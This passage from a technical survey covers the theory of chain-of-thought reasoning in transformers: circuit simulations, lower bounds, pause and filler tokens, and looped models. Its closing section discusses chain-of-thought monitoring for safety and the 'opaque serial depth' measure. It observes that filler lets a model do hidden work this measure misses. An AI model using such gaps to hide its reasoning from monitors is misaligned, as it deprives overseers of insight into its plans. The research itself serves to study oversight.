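In Theorem 3.3, the transformer keeps every intermediate token until the end, but a model could delete much of a long computation once it has the result. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained models to mark what to delete with three special tokens. The first opens a block of reasoning, the second separates the reasoning from its result, and the third closes the block. The system then removes the reasoning and the markers and keeps the result. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026), which adds an external memory to this method, compares the method to a call stack, the record a computer keeps of unfinished function calls.

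A search that tries two options at each of ten levels makes 2,046 choices, and ordinary chain of thought keeps a note of every one. With nested erasing, the context needs to hold only the choices on the current path and the results of finished branches beside it, about 20 notes at most.

Yang and colleagues report that a transformer with 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens reached 97% accuracy on Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house. They also prove that PENCIL can simulate Turing machines with optimal time and memory. According to Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison, this proof uses hard attention and precision that grows like log s.

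The proof concerns a special case that Brösamle and Eckstein call summarised chain of thought, in which the model writes a segment of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. In the simulation, the summary contains the machine's tape, state and head positions. If the model summarises too often, most of its tokens go into copying the tape, and if it waits too long, the context grows well beyond the size of the tape. Both constructions avoid both problems by making the number of simulated steps in a segment proportional to the length of the summary.

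To simulate a million steps on 1,000 cells, the model can cover 1,000 steps per segment. Each segment has a starting summary, 1,000 step tokens and a new summary, about 3,000 tokens in all. The model writes about two million tokens, compared with one million for ordinary chain of thought, but never has more than about 3,000 in its context.

### Low precision with growing depth

Brösamle and Eckstein wanted a proof that works with softmax and with rounded activations and attention weights. Earlier constructions fail quickly under such rounding. In BF16, Merrill and Sabharwal's layer-norm hash gives the neighbouring cells 4 and 5 a score of 1, the same as a true match. With 32-bit numbers, the hash stops separating neighbours at around cell 64.

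The new construction lets depth and width grow like log t and uses only the values −1, 0 and 1 in its vectors. The transformer writes one token per machine step and regularly writes out the head positions in binary. To take the next step, it does the following:

1. It reads the last written head position and adds the moves made since then, one layer at a time.
2. It finds the latest earlier token that wrote to this cell by binary search. Each layer determines one more binary digit of that token's position.
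3. It reads the symbol and applies the machine's rule.

Suppose that tokens 3, 5 and 6 wrote to the cell. Their positions in binary are 011, 101 and 110. Some of these start with 1, so the first digit is 1. One starts with 11, so the second digit is 1. None is 111, so the last digit is 0, and the search ends at token 6. This search replaces the tiny tie-breaking term that earlier proofs needed to prefer later tokens.

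Whole-number vectors also keep the attention scores well apart. If the best score exceeds the next by β, softmax over n tokens differs from hard attention by at most 2n·e^(−β) in total, which is about 0.004 for a million tokens and β = 20. Multiplying the queries and keys by c multiplies β by c², so c ≈ 13 is enough to reach β = 20 when keys have 64 coordinates. The required c grows only like (log t)^(3/4), whereas the older constructions would need a factor that grows polynomially. An extra feed-forward layer then rounds any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that BF16 suffices for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

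Letting depth grow with input length also reduces the need for chain of thought on some problems. With O(log n) layers, transformers can recognise any regular language, including the word problem of S₅, in a single pass by combining the input in a binary tree.

The table compares the constructions for a Turing machine that runs for t steps on s cells, ignoring constant factors. If t is polynomial in n, log t grows in proportion to log n.

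| Construction | What grows | What stays fixed | Decoding steps | Tokens in context | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Theorem 3.3 | Width (log t), position table (t log² t entries) | Depth, precision | t log t | t log t | Softmax, with rounding to zero |
| Pérez and colleagues | Precision (log t) | Depth, width | t | t | Hard |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Precision (log t) | Depth, width | t | t | Hard |
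| Li and Wang | Window and marked distance (s) | Depth, width, precision | t·s | s | Hard |
| Jiang and colleagues | Precision (t), factor on the scores | Depth, width | Exponential in t | Exponential in t | Softmax |
| Yang and colleagues | Precision (log s) | Depth, width | t | s | Hard |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, ordinary | Depth and width (log t), exponent bits (log log t) | Significand bits | t | t | Softmax |
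| Brösamle and Eckstein, summarised | Depth and width (log s), exponent bits (log log s) | Significand bits | t | s | Softmax |

### The Sudoku test

The last two kinds of construction suggest different remedies when a model fails on long chains of thought. More precise numbers should help if precision is the bottleneck, and more layers should help if size is. Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a program that solves hard Sudokus by trying digits and backtracking.

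A model with six layers and width 512 learned the task well when it wrote summaries, with 512 tokens between them. Models of the same size were then trained with ordinary chain of thought, on puzzles that needed at most 1,024 tokens in one run and 16,384 in another. The model trained on the longest puzzles performed poorly at lengths well below the longest it had seen in training. Longer training only partly fixed this.

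Adding two layers solved the problem, while switching the activations from BF16 to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This fits Brösamle and Eckstein's theory better than the log-precision theory. But extra layers can make a model easier to train for many reasons, and if the software used fused attention, the BF16 models already did part of their arithmetic in 32 bits. Brösamle and Eckstein call the experiments a first step.

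A larger model with summaries, 12 layers deep and 768 wide, was trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens without summaries. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each required between one and nine million tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein attribute this to the solver needing the same amount of memory for easy and hard puzzles. A longer search only adds segments, and each segment looks like those in training.

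## How many decoding steps are needed?

The parity circuit for 1,000 bits has 6,993 gates, so the construction in Theorem 3.3 takes 6,993 decoding steps. It needs seven steps for each bit after the first only because the circuit is built from AND and NOT gates. The feed-forward part of a layer can also compute XOR directly, as relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1). With XOR gates, the same kind of transformer writes the running parity in 999 steps.

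The number of gates is therefore only an upper limit on the number of steps. The conversion from transformers to circuits gives a lower limit. A run of T steps becomes a circuit with roughly (n + T)² log n gates, so a problem whose smallest circuit has S gates needs at least about √(S / log n) − n steps. This lower limit rules out short chains of thought for problems that need very large circuits, but it is uninformative when S is below n² log n, as it is for parity.

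### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial numbers of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal relate the number of decoding steps to the time and memory of a Turing machine. They assume numbers with O(log n) bits and one transformer for all input lengths. CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that such transformers solve in t(n) steps. TIME and SPACE are the classes of problems that Turing machines solve within a given time or memory, up to constant factors. A tilde means that powers of log n are also ignored.

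TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME~(n² + t(n)²)

The inclusion on the left comes from their Turing machine simulation, which takes one decoding step per machine step. The simulation needs the idealised attention, stricter masking and modified layer normalisation described earlier. The upper bounds hold with or without these assumptions.

| Steps | Enough for | Cannot go beyond |
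|---|---|---|
| O(log n) | No problem known to benefit | Problems solvable with O(log n) memory |
| O(n) | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine does in linear time | Context-sensitive languages, and time n² up to powers of log n |
| O(n²) | Whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes | Memory n², and time n⁴ up to powers of log n |
| Any polynomial | Every problem in P | P |

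The memory bound holds because a Turing machine can store only the tokens written so far, which takes t(n) cells, and recompute the whole pass for each new token instead of storing the transformer's vectors. A log-precision pass is in uniform TC0, so the recomputation needs only O(log n) cells, which the machine can reuse. For the time bound, the machine runs n + t(n) passes and compares each new position with at most n + t(n) earlier ones. Each comparison is fast because it involves numbers of O(log n) bits.

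For logarithmic steps, Li and colleagues' bound is tighter, since it keeps fixed-point transformers inside TC0.

A linear number of steps is enough for every regular language because the model can write the automaton's state after each symbol. The last token holds the previous state, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward part looks up the new state. For n input symbols, this takes n + 1 steps, including one for the answer. Composing 1,024 permutations of five objects therefore takes 1,025 steps if the vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 possible permutations, compared with 383,625 steps for the AND and NOT gates counted earlier.

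Context-sensitive languages are those that a nondeterministic Turing machine can recognise with memory proportional to the input, so the memory bound means that linear-step transformers recognise only these languages. The time bound means that they can't recognise every context-free language (balanced brackets are one example of the class) unless some algorithm can parse all of them in about n² time. The fastest known parsers take about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, roughly n^2.37. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described the match at linear steps as partial, with a lower bound of linear time and an upper bound of quadratic time.

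Merrill and Sabharwal argued that improving their simulation or their memory bound by more than a logarithmic factor would require a fundamental advance in complexity theory. Williams made such an advance in 2025 when he proved that t machine steps can be simulated in about √(t log t) memory. Their argument is now compatible with a transformer that simulates almost t² machine steps in t decoding steps, though nobody has shown that one exists.

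### Lower bounds for hard attention

A lower bound has to rule out every way of using the intermediate tokens. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved several such bounds for unique hard attention, in which each head copies the value at the single highest-scoring position. Softmax behaves this way when one score far exceeds the others, as in the address lookup of Theorem 3.3. The bounds require a constant number of layers and heads, but everything else may grow with the input, including the width, the precision and the vocabulary of intermediate tokens.

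The table gives their results, ignoring constant factors. |E| is the number of edges in the graph and |V| the number of nodes.

| Task | Steps needed | Steps that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n |
| Middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers | n | n log n, for the whole product |
| Median of n numbers | n | n |
| Is there a path between two nodes? | \|E\| log \|V\| | \|E\| log \|V\| |

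The bound for paths is also linear in the input length, because the prompt lists every edge as a pair of node numbers with log |V| binary digits each.

A head fetches only one token, but its output can depend on all n bits because the whole input influences which token it attends to. For example, a single head can compute the AND of n bits without any intermediate tokens by attending to a 0 if there is one. So these bounds don't follow merely from the fact that parity depends on every bit.

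The proof for parity shows how to prevent this by fixing some of the bits:

1. Fix a small fraction of the input bits so that each vector at the input positions depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c is a constant. An earlier theorem by Hahn shows that a random choice works with positive probability.
2. Take a head at the position that produces the next token. Over all positions and all settings of the free bits, find the highest score that the head could give. Fix the bits, at most c of them, that produce this score. The head now attends to that position whatever the other bits are.
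3. Do the same for every head in every layer, and then for every later token. With H heads and L layers, each token uses up at most cHL free bits.

If the model writes too few tokens, this procedure fixes its answer while some input bits are still free. Flipping one free bit then changes the parity but not the answer, so the model is wrong on one of the two inputs.

The constant c grows so fast with depth that the theorem is of little use for estimating how many tokens are needed in practice. Even in the most favourable case, the proof's recursion gives c = 325 for a model with two layers and two heads. Each token can then use 1,300 bits, so for a million free bits the theorem guarantees only that at least 770 tokens are needed. With three layers, c is more than 10¹⁰⁰.

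The same argument applies to any function that stays undecided when a small fraction of its input is fixed. It gives a sharp division for regular languages, which need either no intermediate tokens or order n of them under hard attention. Languages in AC0, such as the strings that contain 1101, need none, while all others, such as the strings whose number of ones is divisible by 7, need order n.

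Multiplication is hard because of the middle columns in long multiplication. Apart from carries, the middle digit is the parity of about n products of bits. For paths, the proof encodes parity as a graph. One way is to draw two nodes for each bit, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 connects each node to the opposite kind at the next bit, and a 0 connects it to the same kind. A path then leads from the start to the last "odd" node exactly when the number of ones is odd.

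Lower bounds above linear are much harder to prove. Amiri and colleagues point out that a quadratic lower bound on the number of steps would imply a superlinear lower bound on the running time of multitape Turing machines, and such bounds have been extremely difficult to prove even for NP-complete problems.

### Why softmax can need fewer steps

The proof relies on each head attending to a single token, but a softmax head can average over many. At logarithmic precision, this averaging lets the head count. Parity, multiplication and median are all in TC0, so a log-precision transformer of polynomial width can solve each of them in a single pass, and the linear lower bounds do not hold for it.

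They do not hold for every constant-precision model either. The wide model of Theorem 3.8 computes parity block by block, as described earlier, and needs only order n / log n steps with blocks of log₂ n bits. Hard attention cannot do this at any width, because a constant number of heads and layers can combine only a constant number of tokens.

Amiri and colleagues acknowledge that softmax can express more than their model, but they argue that trained transformers struggle on these tasks without chain of thought, regardless of what attention can do in theory. They leave open whether any softmax model could learn a chain of thought much shorter than n.

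Their experiments are consistent with the number of steps growing linearly with input length, with a small constant factor. They trained two-layer softmax transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits and had the models write only every k-th running parity. Training succeeded for k up to about 3, so each token could cover about three bits but not many more.

### The exact number of steps for one layer

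In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) studied a decoder with one layer and one hard-attention head, with no limit on width or precision. They showed that the minimum number of steps it needs to compute a function equals the function's Ehrenfeucht–Haussler rank. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced this rank to study which functions an algorithm can learn from examples.

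The rank is defined on decision trees, in which each inner node reads one input bit and branches on its value, and each leaf gives an output. A leaf has rank 0. If a node's two children have different ranks, the node's rank is the larger of the two. If both have rank r, the node has rank r + 1. The rank of a function is the lowest rank of any tree that computes it.

Take the majority of three bits. A tree can ask for x₁ first:

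- If x₁ = 1, the answer is x₂ OR x₃. The tree asks for x₂, outputs 1 if it is 1, and otherwise asks for x₃. The node for x₃ has two leaves, so its rank is 1. The node for x₂ has a leaf and a child of rank 1, so its rank is also 1.
- If x₁ = 0, the answer is x₂ AND x₃, and the same reasoning gives rank 1.

Both children of the root have rank 1, so the tree has rank 2. A rank-1 tree for this function would need a leaf as a child of its root, which is impossible because no single bit determines the majority of three. The decoder therefore needs exactly two steps.

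In the first step, the head reads x₁. In the second, it searches x₂ and x₃ for a bit equal to x₁. The answer is x₁ if it finds a match and 1 − x₁ otherwise. Two steps are enough for three bits because the head checks x₂ and x₃ in a single search.

In general, a head's scores rank every possible pair of a position and a symbol, and the head attends to the highest-ranked pair that occurs in the input. Barceló and colleagues compare this to repeatedly asking "is letter i equal to σ?" until the first yes. One decoding step therefore covers a single yes and all the noes before it.

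Parity needs exactly n steps, even with free noes. Once the first bit is read, the remaining task is to compute the parity of the other n − 1 bits or its opposite, so the two children of every inner node have equal ranks. The rank therefore goes up by one with each bit.

Barceló and colleagues worked out two other cases. Finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string takes exactly k steps once n ≥ k² + k. Starting from 1 and following a table of n entries t times takes exactly t steps once n > 2t. Using H heads instead of one can reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of H, and the extra heads don't help with these two tasks when the input is long enough. They give the full reduction for parity, since a decoder with 12 heads can read 12 bits per step and finish 1,000 bits in 84 steps.

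The general construction is far too wide to use, because its vectors have a coordinate for every node of a tree. With ten input bits and ten steps, they have more than 20¹⁰ coordinates, or about 10¹³. A decoder built for a particular function can be much smaller. The one for following a table needs only six coordinates, although it needs enough numerical precision to give each of the n positions a distinct value.

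### Steps for measuring how a tree branches

*Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) studies a related problem in which the tree itself is the input. The Strahler number measures how much a tree branches. A leaf has the number 0. Any other node takes the largest number among its children, plus one if at least two children share it. For binary trees, this is the same rule as for the rank of a decision tree.

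A four-layer decoder with two hard-attention heads can compute the Strahler number of a tree with n nodes in 2n − 1 steps. It walks through the tree depth first, crossing every edge once in each direction, and updates the number whenever it returns from a child. The decision tree for the majority of three bits has 11 nodes, so the decoder would find its Strahler number, 2, in 21 steps. A three-layer decoder can find the tree's width, which is the largest number of nodes at any one depth, in n − 1 steps.

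These upper bounds rely on powerful decoding steps. Some of the constructions multiply coordinates together, which an ordinary feed-forward layer can't do exactly. The decoder for the width also passes a list of n distances from each step to the next, so each step does much more than write a token from a fixed vocabulary.

Computing the Strahler number of a binary tree is among the hardest problems in NC1, so a linear number of steps is enough for at least one such problem besides composing permutations. It may not be enough for all of NC1, because translating another problem into a tree can make the input polynomially longer.

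### Limits on information per token

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a transformer can use only a limited amount of information from its context to produce one token. Its model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), cuts the context at an arbitrary point and limits what the part after the cut can learn about the part before it. The later part may receive an *a*-bit summary of the earlier part, which cannot depend on anything after the cut, and up to *b* tokens of its choice from the earlier part. Computation is otherwise unlimited. A problem is BAPO-easy if constant *a* and *b* are enough for every cut and input length.

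Parity is BAPO-easy because one bit, the parity of everything before the cut, is enough to summarize that part of the input, while Majority is hard because the summary would have to contain a count.

If a = 10, there are 1,024 possible summaries, so among 1,025 beginnings with different numbers of ones, two must have the same summary. By construction, all the beginnings also have the same tokens at the positions that attention would choose, so the b selected tokens match too. The same ending can then be added to both beginnings so that ones are the majority in one input but not in the other. The model receives identical information in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

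With chain of thought, the model can select b new tokens at every step, so the beginnings have to share more tokens. There is room for these shared tokens unless the number of steps is proportional to n. Tomlinson and colleagues use this argument to prove that majority needs order n chain-of-thought tokens, as does deciding whether two numbers in a list of n sum to zero with the last number, modulo n². Finding a path in a graph with m edges needs order m tokens.

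They also describe a loophole in BAPO. If the model first copies its whole input, every cut leaves a complete copy on one side, and unlimited computation can then solve any problem, even an undecidable one. BAPO therefore can't give a lower bound above about n tokens for any yes-or-no problem. For upper bounds they use a stricter version, in which the summary must obey the same limits as the model's output. In that version, majority takes at most order n log n tokens, because the model can keep a count in binary.

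Some BAPO-hard problems need fewer than a linear number of tokens. Following a table k times takes k tokens, which matches the exact count for one-layer decoders. If k grows like √n, the problem is still BAPO-hard, but √n tokens are enough.

Tomlinson and colleagues then measured how many reasoning tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 uses on majority, the adding task and paths, with up to 101 numbers, bits or nodes. Without reasoning, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. On easy tasks, such as finding the largest number, token use stayed nearly flat. The model may use more tokens than it needs, since it was still nearly perfect on the adding task and on paths at the largest size when they turned off hidden reasoning and told it to write 200 words.

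Majority is a good test of the premise, because a log-precision transformer can compute it in one pass by averaging the bits. GPT-5.2 fails at it without reasoning on inputs of at most 101 bits. This fits the BAPO account better, though the model may not have learned to count this way.

### Parity of n bits under each account

The table counts all the tokens that the model writes, including the answer.

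| Account | Main assumptions | Tokens for n bits | For 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.3 | Constant precision, width O(log n), AND and NOT gates | 7(n − 1) suffice | 6,993 |
| Running parity | Constant precision, one new bit per token | n suffice | 1,000 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Log precision, one transformer for all lengths | n + 1 suffice | 1,001 |
| Barceló and colleagues | One layer, one hard-attention head | Exactly n | 1,000 |
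| Amiri and colleagues | Hard attention, any constant depth | At least order n | No useful bound |
| Theorem 3.8, in blocks of log₂ n bits | Constant precision, polynomial width | Order n / log n suffice | 111, with ten-bit blocks |
| Theorem 3.2 and its converse | Log precision, polynomial width | 1 | 1 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | One-bit summary of everything before a cut | 1 | 1 |

The figures 6,993, 1,001 and 111 are token counts that suffice in a particular construction, so a smaller count elsewhere doesn't contradict them. The lower bounds of order n apply only to hard attention, where a head cannot combine many tokens. BAPO does not limit computation within each part of the context, so parity is easy in this model even though real transformers often fail to learn it.

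With log precision, a transformer can compute parity in a single pass by counting the ones. An attention head averages the bits, and a feed-forward layer with about n neurons computes a zigzag function of that average that is 0 when the number of ones is even and 1 when it is odd. For 1,000 bits, neighbouring averages differ by 0.001, which 16-bit floating-point numbers can distinguish. A large enough model could therefore compute parity at this length without intermediate tokens, even though Theorem 3.1 implies that constant precision fails on long enough inputs.

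As n grows, the number of tokens a constant-precision transformer needs to compute parity depends on its width and depth. As explained earlier, a constant-depth circuit can simulate T steps if its size may grow like 2^T. Håstad proved in 1986 that constant-depth circuits for parity need a number of gates exponential in a power of n, so a constant-precision transformer needs at least order n^c tokens, where c is positive but shrinks as depth and precision increase. With polynomial width, the number is between n^c and n / log n.

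## Do the intermediate tokens have to carry information, and must a person be able to read it?

In the circuit construction, the tokens carry results that later steps need. Suppose the XOR model wrote a dot at each step instead of a gate's value. At step 7 it would look up gates 4 and 8 and find two dots instead of the values it has to combine.

A row of dots can still help, because each dot adds a position with its own vector and its own column of L layers. This gives the model more room to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add serial steps. The dots are the same for every input, so the model can process them and the input in a single pass, in which information still moves up through only L layers. If the number of dots is polynomial in n, so is the length of the whole sequence, and by Theorem 3.1 an AC0 circuit can simulate the pass. A constant-precision transformer therefore can't compute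 parity at every input length with polynomially many dots, though it can with n informative tokens.

Li and colleagues use this to explain a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, whose paper popularised CoT prompting. Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write only dots, as many as the tokens it would need to solve the problem. The model did no better than when it answered directly. This result fits the theory but doesn't confirm it. The problems may have needed more serial steps than one pass provides, or training may not have taught the model to compute anything useful at a dot.

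### What blank tokens can do

Tokens that carry no information are called pause, filler or padding tokens. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) show that transformers with O(log n) width and polynomially many pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if it is logarithmic.

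The construction gives every gate and every wire of a circuit its own pause token, and the position embeddings encode how they connect. Two transformer layers evaluate one level of the circuit. In the first, each wire token copies the value at the start of its wire. In the second, each gate token adds up the values of its incoming wires and applies a threshold.

Take a circuit that checks whether a string of four bits contains two neighbouring ones. It has three AND gates, one for each pair of neighbours, and one OR gate that combines them. That makes four gates and nine wires, so the model needs 13 pause tokens. On the input 0110, it runs as follows:

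1. Layer 1 copies the bits to the six wires that lead into the AND gates: 0, 1, then 1, 1, then 1, 0.
2. Layer 2 computes the three ANDs: 0, 1, 0.
3. Layer 3 copies these to the three wires that lead into the OR gate.
4. Layer 4 computes the OR, which is 1.

For 1,000 bits, the circuit needs 3,997 pause tokens but still only four layers. The number of tokens depends on the circuit's size, and the number of layers depends on its depth, so pause tokens can't replace layers. London and Kanade also prove that, for any fixed number of layers, transformers with some larger number of layers can solve more problems, even when both have polynomially many pause tokens.

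Narrow transformers with padding can thus express the same two classes as the polynomial-width transformers in Theorems 3.7 and 3.8. London and Kanade prove that padding adds power at constant precision, because circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate all narrow transformers without pause tokens, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. They couldn't prove a gain at logarithmic precision because known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are only slightly above linear in the number of wires, while simulating attention between all pairs of tokens takes at least order n² wires.

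London and Kanade's transformers have different parameters for different input lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, used one transformer for all lengths, with idealised attention and no position embeddings. Their model evaluates a logical formula instead of a stored circuit. For example, to check whether some 1 comes before some 0, it needs a padding token for every pair of positions (i, j). The token for (3, 7) checks whether position 3 holds a 1 and position 7 a 0, and later layers combine the results from all the tokens. A 100-bit input needs 10,000 such tokens, and in general a formula with k variables needs n^k tokens for an n-bit input. Formulas that can also use the quantifier "for most pairs of positions" describe exactly the problems in uniform TC0.

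They also showed that padding can undo causal masking, which stops a decoder from looking ahead. A masked model with ℓ layers can imitate an unmasked model with ℓ layers by using ℓ blocks of n padding tokens, where each block reads the previous block and so sees the whole input. The proof that small decoders with too few layers cannot follow a chain of table lookups depended on masking, so a decoder with enough padding should need far fewer layers for that task.

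Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that padded transformers can solve the same classes of problems with softmax or idealised attention, and with narrow or wide vectors, provided each position holds at least order log n bits in total. Only precision and depth change which classes they can solve. In the softmax proofs, the model can sharpen its attention as inputs get longer.

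### Whether trained models use filler

Training a model to use pause tokens is difficult. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. The models never did better than guessing when trained only on the final answer. They learned only when the pause tokens had labels too. With n pause tokens, the label at the j-th one was whether the input contained at least j ones, which is what the threshold gates in a parity circuit would compute.

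With these labels, models with pause tokens did best. Masked models without them did no better than chance by 100 bits, while unmasked models stayed nearly perfect up to 200. However, the masked models without pause tokens received running parities as labels, because only the last position can see the whole input. This difference in labels may account for part of the gap.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman had already shown in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that filler tokens can match CoT on certain tasks. According to London and Kanade, this too required training on steps that the model can carry out in parallel. One suitable task is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. Twenty numbers form 1,140 triples, and a model could check a different one at each filler token.

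A 2023 Redwood Research study, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no gain for the commercial models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Pfau and colleagues warned against extrapolating from this result to larger models.

Newer models do benefit from filler tokens. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, published *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, which tested models on maths questions they had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of relatively easy competition questions correctly, and 51% when the prompt contained filler before the answer, such as a count from 1 upwards. If filler had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in ten million.

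The gain from filler doesn't depend on how the prompt describes it. Greenblatt varied the wording because the filler might work as an ordinary change of prompt, for instance by suggesting that the question deserves care. Accuracy was 51.1% with the standard prompt and a count to 300, 50.4% without the text explaining the filler, and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers distractors. These results don't show what the model computes during the filler.

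Repeating the question also helped many recent models, plausibly because of masking. The model processes each sentence of the first copy before it has seen what the question asks, but every position in the second copy can attend to the whole question, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's blocks of padding.

### Serial steps without text

A gate's value could also return to the first layer without becoming a token. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input. If the circuit model did this, it could copy coordinate 4 into coordinate 1 of the next position and evaluate the same circuit without writing any visible tokens.

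A looped transformer does something similar at every position at once. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly, each time starting from the vectors the previous pass produced. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved that T loops can simulate T steps of CoT. In this view, CoT is a looped model that produces one thought per iteration, while an ordinary looped model can produce many.

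They also trained looped models on three synthetic tasks: adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers, following a trail of 32 backward jumps through a string of letters (where guessing gives 25% accuracy), and solving school-style arithmetic problems (where guessing gives about 14%).

| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | As many separate layers as loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% |
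| Following 32 jumps | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% |
| Arithmetic problems | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% |

The looped model has as many weights as the single layer, so the gain comes from extra serial computation rather than extra storage. Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models with about a billion weights. Looped versions predicted text less well than an unlooped 24-layer model, but on reasoning tasks they came much closer to it and sometimes beat it.

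The number of loops relative to the number of CoT steps depends on the shape of the problem. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a computation as a graph whose nodes are small operations, like the gates of a circuit. CoT evaluates one node per step, as in Theorem 3.3. A looped model evaluates all nodes at the same depth together, so the number of loops grows with the graph's depth.

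Composing 1,024 permutations in pairs takes 1,023 compositions in ten rounds. A model using CoT writes about a thousand tokens to do this, while a looped model needs a number of loops proportional to the number of rounds. If each operation depends on the one before, depth equals size and looping doesn't reduce the number of steps.

The looped model must also store its intermediate results without lengthening its input, so in this version Xu and Sato assumed that the computation never has to hold more than O(n) values at once. Their later paper, *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), instead lets the model grow with the graph and also covers Coconut. With logᵏ n iterations and log precision, both kinds of latent model solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, which is TC0 with depth O(logᵏ n) instead of constant depth.

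CoT with logᵏ n steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The proof uses an earlier result that a constant-depth circuit can simulate O(log n) steps. For n = 1,024 and k = 2, the 100 steps split into ten blocks of ten, so ten such circuits in a row simulate the whole run. If TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, as most theorists expect, latent models are strictly more powerful than CoT for the same number of iterations.

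| What the model adds | What it feeds back to the first layer | Constant precision | Log precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many blank tokens | Nothing | AC0 | TC0 |
| O(logᵏ n) tokens of CoT | Tokens | At most ACᵏ⁻¹ | At most TCᵏ⁻¹ |
| O(logᵏ n) loops, with polynomial width or padding | Vectors | ACᵏ | TCᵏ |
| Polynomially many tokens of CoT | Tokens | P/poly | P/poly |

The table leaves out differences in uniformity, and k is at least 1. A loop takes more arithmetic than a CoT step, because it recomputes the vectors of the whole sequence while a decoding step adds one column. Xu and Sato argue that the time per iteration is still similar on modern hardware, which handles large parallel computations efficiently and spends much of each decoding step fetching stored values.

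They found one advantage for CoT, in approximate counting. The goal there is to estimate the number of solutions to a set of constraints, such as the ways to colour a map, because exact counting is usually intractable. A model that picks its tokens at random can use sampling to produce a reliable estimate, which a deterministic latent model cannot always do. This advantage comes from randomness, not from text, so Theorem 3.3, which assumes greedy decoding, doesn't provide it.

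Later methods combine these ideas. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes systems that compress written reasoning into a few vectors and train a model to generate the vectors instead of the text. The paper's own model refines a fixed set of such vectors together over several loops.

### The argument that hard reasoning must be visible

If a transformer can do only a bounded amount of serial work between tokens, then a long serial computation has to pass through its text. Safety researchers hope to use this for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning for signs of deception or harmful plans. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring is promising partly because thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks.

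*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measurement. It treats a model's whole run, including all its decoding steps, as one large circuit in which some points count as interpretable, normally the input, the output and the chain-of-thought tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between interpretable points, using the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. The size limit rules out circuits that look up the answer in a table of every possible answer.

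A gate may add or multiply two numbers, or apply a simple function to one. Adding 4 numbers takes two levels, since the circuit adds them in pairs. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of 4 neurons and one output:

- The first hidden layer takes 2 levels, one to multiply and one to replace negative numbers with zero.
- The second takes 4 levels: one to multiply, two to add and one to replace negative numbers.
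- The output takes 3, since it multiplies and adds but stops there.

The depth is therefore at most 9. Finding the shallowest circuit is intractable in general, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute upper bounds by exhibiting a circuit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they found by hand:

| Model | Opaque serial depth at full context, at most | Levels added when the context doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
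| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

The last column shows why filler has little effect on this measure. Doubling the largest model's context with blank tokens adds 20 levels to a total of more than 11,000. Yet filler raised Opus 4.5's score by six points, so a model can do useful hidden work that this measure isn't designed to detect.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes the bound, and its results are about 28% higher than their own calculations. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But their mixture-of-experts example has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, so the number of layers explains much of the difference.

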